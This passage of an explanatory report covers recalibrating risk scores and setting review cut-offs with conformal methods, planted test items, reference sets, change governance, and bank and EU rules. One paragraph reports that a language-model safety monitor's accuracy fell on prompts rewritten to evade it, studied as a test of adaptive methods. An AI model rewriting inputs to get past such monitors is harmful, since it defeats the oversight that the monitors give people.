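*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk of error. The engineer sorts the labelled items by score and calculates the error rate in small groups. Wherever a group has a higher error rate than the next group up, the engineer merges the two and uses their combined error rate. For example, if 3 of 100 items scoring about 2% are wrong, but only 2 of 100 items scoring about 3% are wrong, all 200 get a corrected score of 2.5%. The merging continues until the error rate never falls as the score rises.

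Isotonic regression can fit a distortion of almost any shape, but it requires many more errors. The company's 20-day audit found 41 errors among 10,000 cleared items. With so few errors, isotonic regression would produce only a few distinct scores, and a cut-off can't separate items with the same score.

A *base-rate correction* requires no new curve at all. It uses the old error rate, the new one and a single multiplication:

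new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose the company's model improves. Reviewers now find 300 errors a day instead of 600, and an audit estimates that they miss 200 instead of 400. The base rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, or from odds of 0.0101 to 0.0050, so the engineer multiplies the odds of every score by 0.4975. For a score of 5%, the odds fall from 0.0526 to 0.0262, which is a risk of 2.6%. An item now needs an old score of about 9.6% to have a true risk of 5%, so the company can stop reviewing items with old scores between 5% and 9.6%.

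The correction is right only if errors have become rarer or more common without changing in kind. The instant transfers broke that condition. They raised the company's base rate from 1% to 1.2%, so the correction would make every score about a fifth higher. A transfer that scored 0.5% would score 0.6%, although the risk among cleared transfers was almost 3%. The scores of all the older types, which had been right, would become too high, so the engineer has to fit a separate curve for the transfers.

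Recalibration barely changes the order of the items, so it can't help when the score ranks them badly. The queue contains no items below 5%, so that part of the curve also depends on outcomes from the audit sample.

Yu and colleagues show that much of the benefit of a more elaborate risk model can come from recalibration alone. They compared two ways of estimating the risk of error for 12 standard classifiers of river temperature. One used six groups of signals, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. The other used only the classifier's confidence and predicted class. Both included Platt scaling, a recalibration method, on the same data. Each beat the uncorrected confidence on six of the 12 classifiers, and the extra signals did not reliably improve on the simpler method.

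Recalibration helps most when the scores are poorly calibrated. The six-signal model cut the daily cost for a deliberately overconfident classifier from the equivalent of 1.478 reviews to 0.566, but raised it for the study's main classifier, which was already well calibrated. An engineer should therefore test a correction on later data before using it.

### Recomputing the cut-off

Once the scores are right, the simplest way to reset the cut-off is to put current costs into the cost rule. This cut-off has the lowest expected cost if the probabilities and costs are correct, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. A language model that decides when to escalate may have to be given the costs or fine-tuned to follow the rule.

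Human review can waste money if it is based on outdated cost figures. When Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a hot day cost as much as five reviews, sending days to human reviewers cost slightly more than leaving everything to the software, but it cost 19.2% less when they raised the assumed cost of a miss to ten reviews.

The cut-off should also account for reviewers' accuracy. With simulated reviewers who were right 70% of the time, a cut-off designed for perfect reviewers cost 1.994 a day. A cut-off that allowed for their mistakes reduced the cost to 1.563 a day and the share of days reviewed from 44.0% to 36.8%. That was still almost three times the cost with perfect reviewers, so resetting the cut-off does not remove the need for better reviewing.

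A company may prefer to set a limit on errors and find the cut-off that meets it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a method with a guarantee. The company takes n items with known outcomes and defines a loss for each one, between 0 and a maximum B. It then chooses the least strict setting λ at which

n/(n + 1) × (average loss at λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The second term on the left is a safety margin that treats the next item as if it had the worst possible loss.

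Suppose the company wants missed errors to make up at most 0.3% of all outputs, down from 0.4% now. It reviews 10,000 outputs drawn at random, whatever their scores, and counts a loss of 1 for each error that a given cut-off would let through without review. The formula then allows 29 such errors. The present 5% cut-off would let through about 40, so the company has to lower it to roughly 2%. The method applies the limit even when doing so loses money. Here, the lower cut-off adds about 3,600 reviews a day, which cost $7,200 and prevent errors worth $4,400.

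The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next item, averaged over all the samples the company might have drawn, is at most α. With about 30 errors in the sample, the true rate at the chosen cut-off could easily be 0.25% or 0.35%.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states the two assumptions behind the guarantee. First, the items in the sample and the next item must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them come independently from the same source. Drift breaks this assumption, so the company has to repeat the procedure whenever its inputs change. Second, each item's loss must never rise as the setting becomes stricter.

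Imperfect reviewers break the second assumption, because if they sometimes reject good outputs, sending them more outputs can create new mistakes. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a standard remedy, which replaces each item's loss with the worst loss it would have at the current setting or any stricter one. This would not work here, because every good output that a reviewer would wrongly reject counts as a loss even when the pipeline clears it without review. With reviewers who reject 16% of good outputs, no cut-off could meet a limit of 0.3%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that adding one item to the sample hardly changes the chosen setting. A rising loss is therefore acceptable if the engineer can show in some other way that the method is stable.

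### A cut-off that adjusts itself

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption that future data will resemble past data. Their method is for systems that give a range or a set of answers instead of a single one. For example, an insurer's model might estimate that a repair will cost between $900 and $1,300, and send any claim with a range wider than $500 to a person.

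The insurer picks a target α for how often the true cost may fall outside the range, say 10%. The model builds each range for a working level α(t), which moves after every outcome:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the true cost fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ sets how fast the level moves. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005.

| Claim | Working level | True cost | err | Next level |
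|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | outside the range | 1 | 9.55% |
| 2 | 9.55% | inside | 0 | 9.60% |
| 3 | 9.60% | inside | 0 | 9.65% |
| 4 | 9.65% | outside | 1 | 9.20% |

A lower level makes the ranges wider, so people see more claims. Each miss lowers the level by 0.45 points and each hit raises it by 0.05, so nine hits offset one miss. The level therefore stops drifting only when one claim in ten is a miss.

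Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever happens to the data, the share of misses over T outcomes differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (T × γ)

With the insurer's numbers, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 claims it is 18 percentage points, which is too loose to be much use, and after 100,000 it is 0.18 points. The bound also applies only to the overall average, so the method could miss far too often on one kind of claim and too rarely on the rest.

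They tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move from day to day. With a fixed level, the ranges failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks. A larger γ reacts faster but makes the ranges jump about more. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), describes a method that adapts to changes in the size of the shift and gives guarantees over shorter periods.

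Every market price is known the next day, but the company learns the outcome only for outputs in the review queue. Suppose it applied the same rule directly to its cut-off, with a target of 0.4% and err equal to 1 whenever a cleared output turns out to be wrong. Each missed error would lower the cut-off by about 0.5 points, and every other output would raise it by 0.002 points. Reviewers have corrected the errors in the queue, so none counts as a miss, and 3,000 reviewed items could raise the cut-off by as much as six points in a day. If an engineer counted those errors as misses instead, about ten of them would lower the cut-off to zero. In both cases, the cut-off would move without any information about cleared outputs.

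### Adjusting with partial feedback

Recent research has tried to make such methods work when most outcomes stay unknown. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that can either act on an item or ask for the correct answer, but not both. It asks with a fixed probability. When it asks, it works out how every possible threshold would have done on that item, and gives the result extra weight to account for the items it didn't ask about. It then becomes more likely to use the thresholds that did well.

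Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a safety monitor that sorts language-model prompts into 14 categories, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. The monitor was trained on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade it. The method used about 5% of the labels, while adaptive conformal inference used all of them. To include the right category equally often, the method had to list somewhat more categories than adaptive conformal inference did. Skalse and colleagues call this gap "surprisingly small".

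The result is encouraging for audit samples, but accuracy was modest. In one test on the rewritten prompts, the monitor listed about three categories on average, and its list included the right one on 72% of prompts when requests for a label were counted as failures.

The guarantee is also too loose for a pipeline where errors are rare. The promised coverage falls short of the target by

(2 × √ln(number of thresholds) + 1) / T^(1/3)

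With 32 thresholds and a million items, the method's guarantee is 4.7 percentage points. To bring it down to 0.1 points, the company would have to process about 105 billion outputs, which would take almost 2,900 years. The method did better than its guarantee in practice, but the company can't count on that in advance. The proof also assumes that the sequence of items doesn't depend on what the system does, which fails when fraudsters change tactics after each blocked payment. Asking reviewers about suspicious items more often does not improve the guarantee.

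*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses the opposite kind of feedback. The language model answers a question if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise says it doesn't know. The system learns from users' thumbs up or down on the answers it gives. In a review pipeline, this is like hearing from customers about cleared items.

A single thumbs down gives information about many confidence thresholds. If the model answered with a confidence of 0.8 and was wrong, every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed the same mistake. Using this fact, Lee and colleagues prove that any excess of wrong answers over the target shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, even if an adversary picks each question after seeing how the system has behaved. They report that the method kept the error rate under control with GPT-5.4 and Llama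 3.1, on factual questions and in dialogues, while the system still answered a reasonable share of the questions. The method depends on users who rate the answers and can recognise a wrong one. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers a case between receiving only ratings and always learning the true answer, in which the system learns the true answer only if its set of answers included it.

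For a company with a 0.4% error rate, auditing periodically and then deliberately changing the cut-off still seems safer than updating it automatically. Automatic updating is more promising where errors are common and feedback is plentiful.

### Planting items with known answers

Recalibration and most of these cut-off methods rely on reviewers' verdicts, so the company should check its reviewers before it recalibrates scores or resets the cut-off. The most direct check is to plant items whose correct answers it already knows among those sent for review.

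Suppose the company mixes 200 known errors and 200 known good outputs into the queue. At launch, reviewers reject 168 of the errors and 32 of the good outputs, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. A year later, they reject 138 errors and 14 good outputs. Their sensitivity is still about 2, but their criterion has risen to 0.5, give or take 0.16. They therefore need a clearer standard more than training in spotting errors. Without the known good outputs, the company would know only that reviewers were missing more errors.

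Airports have used planted items for years. *Threat image projection* adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the method shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

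At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put one. Screeners judged 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected into bags. They would therefore probably catch fewer than 88% of real threats. Detection rates for projected threats are still useful for comparing screeners, since those with higher rates also do better in certification tests.

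### Whether planted items improve reviewing

Planted items can also change the behavior of the reviewers they are meant to measure. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven laboratory attempts to stop people from missing rare targets. The only one that raised detection inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but false alarms rose as well. Caruso and colleagues explain that people use the bursts to judge how common targets are and carry that expectation into the rest of the task.

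Studies differ on how long the effect lasts. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite work in which it wore off within a few dozen images, while Wolfe's phone-app study found no weakening over a block of 80. Chen and Howe therefore planted targets throughout, and compared this with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. In their protocol, one person read each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. The participants, mostly students, knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

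When the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours, people probably found more of them, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double reading. An easier version with letters showed weak signs of improvement. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but two earlier studies, of cervical screeners and airport staff, found that bursts improved sensitivity, so the question isn't settled.

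Planting many errors is therefore mainly a way to lower a criterion that has risen too far. If only 150 of 3,000 items in the company's queue are wrong, raising the share of errors from 5% to 20% would take about 560 planted errors a day and cost more than $1,100. Measuring the criterion takes less work, since it requires only 400 planted items once in a while.

### Keeping the test hidden

People may be more careful when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts usually know when a case is a test, and that this may inflate their accuracy. In a 1977 US study, laboratories received both declared and disguised test samples and made more errors on the disguised ones.

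The crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, therefore began to disguise its tests in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how quality staff invent suspects, fill in police forms and submit blood, drugs, guns and fingerprints as if they came from real crimes. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 planted cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. Analysts get a gift card for spotting a test and pay a dollar for mistaking a real case for one.

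With no failures in 901 cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.33%, if the planted cases were as hard as real ones. There is much less evidence for some departments, such as digital forensics, which had ten cases. Work could also be rated "satisfactory" despite some mistakes. In one case an analyst captured only part of a phone's text messages, and in another two people overlooked a request for fingerprints. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases, and those changes may be more useful than the perfect score.

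### Blind double review and re-graded cases

Planted items cover only the errors that someone thought of planting. The double review used in audits can also test reviewers on real cases in the queue. The Houston laboratory hid the first verdict from the second examiner in 40 firearms examinations. The examiners reached different conclusions in eight of them and settled all eight by discussion. The same department had no failures in its 25 planted firearms cases, so double review revealed a kind of uncertainty that the planted cases hadn't.

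With only 40 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 9% to 36%. And if a whole team has become more lenient, its members will still agree with one another.

To detect a shift in the whole team's standards, the company has to compare its reviewers' current grades with their earlier ones. It can keep a set of *reference cases* and mix them, unmarked, into the queue at intervals for reviewers to grade again. Because the cases stay the same, any consistent change in the grades comes from the reviewers.

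Suppose reviewers reject 120 of 300 reference cases in January and 96 of the same 300 in July, after switching 30 from "reject" to "approve" and six the other way. If the reviewers were just inconsistent, the 36 switches would split about evenly. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the team has become more lenient.

Borderline cases are the best ones to regrade, because a shift in the criterion changes few verdicts on obvious cases. Reviewers may remember a striking case, so the company should leave months between gradings. Less evidence supports this method in human teams than supports planted items, and much of the support for it comes from reasoning. It is easier to use with software. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues test their language-model labeller against cases that policy experts have labelled, before launch and periodically afterwards. They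 also send a random part of each day's sample to people.

### When the standard itself is out of date

The main objection to this is that reference cases also go out of date. A letter promising a refund may have been correct in January but wrong now. If the company trains its reviewers to match January's answers, it will teach them to approve letters that are now wrong.

Even if the policy hasn't changed, the old answers in a reference set may be worse than the new ones. Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift, which may make the first answers the least carefully considered.

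But newer criteria aren't always better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed the same changes in people's criteria and asked whether they were genuine or only a reaction to the outputs people had seen. Some themes became less common in the criteria after people looked at outputs, possibly because the examples had narrowed their attention. A team that always follows its latest judgement could gradually stop checking for errors the model isn't currently making.

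The company can deal with both risks by keeping two sets. A *frozen set* never changes, and it measures how far reviewers have moved. A *refreshed set* contains recent outputs with answers that the people responsible for the policy have agreed on, and it defines the current standard. The two together help to explain a change:

| Agreement with the frozen set | Agreement with the refreshed set | Likely explanation |
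|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Neither the standard nor the reviewers have moved much |
| Falls | Steady | Reviewers have followed a change in the standard |
| Steady | Falls | Reviewers still apply the old standard |
| Falls | Falls | Reviewers have drifted, or the new standard is unclear |

Suppose the company made its refund policy more generous in April. The policy's owners go through the frozen reference set again and find that 22 of the 30 cases that reviewers stopped rejecting between January and July are now acceptable. They record the new answers next to the old ones, with the date and the reason. That leaves eight switches towards leniency and six towards strictness, and a difference that small is no sign of drift. Without the record, a manager might have retrained reviewers who were applying the policy correctly.

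The refreshed set works only if its answers are independent of the reviewers' recent decisions. If the company took them from last month's queue, any drift would become the new standard, and agreement would stay high even as the reviewers' judgments shifted. Pinterest has policy experts label its set. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), Pinterest uses the set to measure the effect of a policy change and how well reviewers and models adapt, and to distinguish changes in the content from instability in the labelling system.

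A frozen set also becomes less useful as the outputs change. A set frozen before instant transfers launched contains none, so it can't show whether reviewers have become more lenient about them. The company will eventually have to replace the set. If reviewers grade both the old and new sets in the same month, the company can compare later results with earlier ones.

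## Who may change the criteria, and what the law requires

An engineer who recalibrates the scores without knowing that a supervisor has already moved the cut-off can make both corrections fail. A change procedure prevents this by setting out who may change the escalation criteria and what they must check and write down first. Much of such a procedure rests on professional judgement. The evidence for having one comes mainly from banks that went wrong without one, with little from organisations that adopted one and did better.

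### An owner outside the review budget

The company's review manager pays for reviews but not for missed errors, so the manager gains from a higher cut-off even when the company loses. The company should therefore give the decision to a named person outside the review team, such as the head of risk, who is accountable for both costs. Someone accountable only for missed errors would set the cut-off too low. Lowering it from 5% to 2.5% would catch another 75 errors a day, worth $3,000, but the 2,000 extra reviews would cost $4,000.

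The owner can allow the review manager to deal with a sudden backlog by raising the cut-off to 6% for up to a week. The software then returns it to 5% unless the owner agrees to an extension. The return is automatic because people forget to reverse temporary changes, as happened with TD Bank's cash scenarios.

The penalty against U.S. Bank shows the danger of letting the review budget set the cut-off. But a separate owner for the cut-off might not have been enough there, since even the chief compliance officer helped hide the caps. The owner's figures should therefore also go to someone the owner doesn't control.

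Bank regulators broadly share this view. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. It also warns about conflicts of interest, for example between the people who build a model and those who validate it. But it says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the company is organised. A company too small for a separate risk department could have a second person approve each change.

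### Replaying a change before approving it

Before approving a change, the owner should know which outputs will enter and leave the queue. Engineers can find out by running a recent day's outputs through the new settings.

Suppose the company wants to install a new version of its scoring model. On the replayed day, both versions escalate 3,000 items, so the escalation rate stays at 3%, but the new version drops 800 of the old items and adds 800 others. Reviewers had already found 160 errors among the dropped items. Nobody has reviewed the added items, so the company draws 200 of them at random and finds 16 errors, which suggests about 64 in all 800 and probably no more than 100. The new version would therefore catch about 96 fewer errors a day, at a cost of $3,840. The 200 test reviews cost $400.

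This shortcut works for a new scoring model. But if the company replaces the model that writes the outputs, the old verdicts no longer apply, and reviewers have to judge new samples.

Zhang and Yang's comparison of model versions is good evidence for testing upgrades this way.

The owner then records the decision in a log:

| Date | Proposed change | Reason | Daily effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
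| 3 March | Cut-off from 5% to 6% | Volume at 150,000, backlog growing | 500 fewer reviews, 27 more missed errors | Approved until 10 March |
| 14 May | New scoring model | Vendor's upgrade | 800 items in, 800 out, 96 fewer errors caught | Refused |
| 2 June | Repeat payments to known suppliers skip review | Reviewers found 2 errors in the last 3,000 | 150 fewer reviews, one more missed error every ten days | Approved for 12 months |

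Each entry should also name who asked for the change and who approved it. The log has to cover everything that can change what people review, including exclusions, allow-rules, caps, prompts, and reviewer instructions. Software can record most of these changes automatically, but a person has to supply the reason.

A vendor might update its model without telling the company that uses it. To detect this, the company can save 1,000 outputs and have the model score them again every week. If the scores differ by more than they normally do between runs, the vendor has probably changed something.

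### Events that call for a new test

Some changes happen outside the pipeline's settings, so nobody would propose them in the log. The company can agree in advance which of these events require a new test:

| Event | When the company acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New product or type of customer | From the first day, for four weeks | Audits 250 of the new items a day separately |
| New model or prompt | Before installation | Replays a recent day |
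| Volume growth | At 120,000 outputs a day, when the queue reaches 90% of capacity | Compares the cost of hiring with the cost of a higher cut-off |
| Staff cuts | Before capacity falls below 3,300 reviews a day | Makes the same comparison |
| No event for a year | After 12 months | Reviews every exclusion and cap, and ends those that nobody can justify |

TD's experience with Zelle supports testing new products. The exact limits, such as 90% of capacity or 12 months, are judgement calls, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

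The Federal Reserve's guidance has a similar list for model monitoring, which covers changes in products, activities, clients, data and market conditions, but not staffing. A bank could therefore monitor its model well and still miss the effect of losing a quarter of its investigators.

### Money that the backlog can't take

Auditing 500 cleared items a day costs the company $1,000, a sixth of what it spends on ordinary reviews. When the team falls behind, audits are the easiest reviews to drop because no customer is waiting for them. The money should therefore come from the owner's budget, and moving auditors to the backlog should be logged like any other change.

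A mathematical argument supports auditing cleared items, but the argument for protecting the budget rests on examples such as U.S. Bank's abandoned tests. The company still has to judge how much to spend, based on how quickly it wants to notice a change.

### US rules for banks

New York has the most specific rule on thresholds. Part 504 of its banking regulations, in force since 2017, applies to state-regulated banks, check cashers and money transmitters. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), these institutions must carry out "ongoing analysis" of the scenarios, rules, threshold values and assumptions in their transaction monitoring. They also need written protocols for how they investigate alerts and who decides what to do about them.

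The board or a senior officer must certify compliance with Part 504 every year, as the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel (2016) explains. Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation* (2017) gives the deadline as 15 April. Part 504 does not specifically require banks to sample transactions that raised no alert, but a bank would struggle to analyse a threshold properly without looking at any transactions below it.

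The federal rule is more general. It currently requires a bank's anti-money-laundering programme to have internal controls, independent testing of compliance, a named person responsible for daily compliance, and staff training (FinCEN, 2026). An independent tester may well sample unflagged transactions, but the rule doesn't specify that step.

FinCEN proposed to replace this rule in April 2026, and Morrison Foerster still described the replacement as a proposal in late October. Banks would have 12 months to prepare after a final rule, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could bring certain actions only for the most serious failures to carry it out, according to FinCEN's summary. A bank might then face less pressure to fix one outdated threshold, unless the failure was serious enough to allow those actions.

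Guidance on model risk used to be the main source of detailed expectations about testing. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, along with a 2021 statement on how it applied to money-laundering models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, and suggests recalibrating or rebuilding a model that keeps missing its targets. The guidance isn't binding, and regulators can't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

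The guidance also excludes simple deterministic rules, as well as generative and agentic AI, so banks have to work out suitable controls for those themselves. If a bank uses a fixed $10,000 deposit limit, a trained risk score, and a language model that closes easy alerts, only the trained score clearly falls within the guidance. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

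### EU rules

The EU AI Act concentrates on whether people can intervene. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. A random audit of cleared items would be a good way to do this, but the article doesn't prescribe one. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so many of the pipelines described earlier may fall outside these articles.

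The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. Under Article 20, all but the smallest platforms must let users appeal moderation decisions, and may not decide those appeals by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up, but a harmful post that nobody reports doesn't get this check. Article 15 requires moderation reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, but it doesn't say how platforms should measure them.

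| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Testing of cleared items | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Part 504 | Binding | Implied by the analysis of thresholds | Named people decide on alerts |
| FinCEN's programme rule | Binding, replacement proposed | Left to the independent tester | A named person runs daily compliance |
| US model risk guidance | Not binding | Recommended in general terms, as outcomes analysis | Independent experts challenge the model |
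| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponement proposed in 2025 | Performance monitoring, method left open | People must be able to override the system |
| EU Digital Services Act | Binding | Error indicators, method left open | People must supervise appeals |

A company could have a person review every escalated item and let customers appeal to a person, and still not know how many errors it lets through.

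### Whether paperwork discourages useful changes

Banks have long argued that rules like these make monitoring worse. When New York proposed Part 504, the Electronic Transactions Association's *Regulating Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Systems Maintained by Banks* (2016) warned that fixed requirements could stop companies from adapting their programmes as their risks changed. It also objected that compliance officers could face criminal penalties for certifying a programme in good faith. The final rule was softer in that it applies many of its provisions only where relevant and requires a programme that is "reasonably designed".

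Rowe and Strand (2021), in *Request for Information and Comment*, made a similar case for the American Bankers Association. Several bankers had told them that they delayed or abandoned changes when it was unclear whether these would require a full validation. Examiners often wanted a new system to run alongside the old one, which could take six to twelve months or longer. Criminals keep changing their methods, and banks may need to update sanctions lists daily, so a cut-off that takes a year to change will usually be out of date. The reports of delays come from an interested group, and one regional bank said it had seen none, but the problem is plausible.

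Rowe and Strand also argue that changing a threshold is minor and needs only a high-level review. Whether the change is minor depends on how many items it affects. At 200,000 outputs a day, raising the company's cut-off from 5% to 8.5% removes 2,000 items a day from review.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Request for Information and Comment* (2021) objected to reviewing transactions that had raised no alert, calling the extra layer of human review "extraordinarily inefficient". The objection is right about reviewing all of them, which would cost the company $194,000 a day, compared with $1,000 for a sample of 500. The institute also reports that banks may sample these transactions to look for missed cases.

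Regulators have mostly answered by promising flexibility. In a 2021 statement, they told banks that they could update their models quickly and did not have to test the same thing twice. The Bank Policy Institute welcomed this but said that examiners had often treated the older guidance as binding. In the 2026 guidance, regulators state more explicitly that it is not binding and accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. The Clearing House (2026), which represents large banks, supported FinCEN's proposal but still wanted changes. It complained that many of the proposal's most important principles appear only in the preamble, and it asked for a more tailored approach to model risk in anti-money-laundering work.

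The company can avoid most of the delay by matching the check to the type of change. Routine updates to a sanctions list can go live at once, with an automatic log entry. An urgent change that sends more items to review can also go live at once if the team has capacity, followed by a replay within the week. Changes that remove items from review should wait for the replay, which takes hours or days. Rowe and Strand suggest using historical data instead of long parallel runs.

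The Bank Policy Institute adds that banks find it hard to switch off old rules, even ones that have led to very few reports, because they worry about what they might miss. Suppose one of the company's rules sends 100 items a day to review, and reviewers have found one error in the last 2,000. The company can keep the rule marking items but send only ten a day to review. If reviewers find no errors in 30 days, or 300 items, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, well below the 5% cut-off, and the company can retire the rule.
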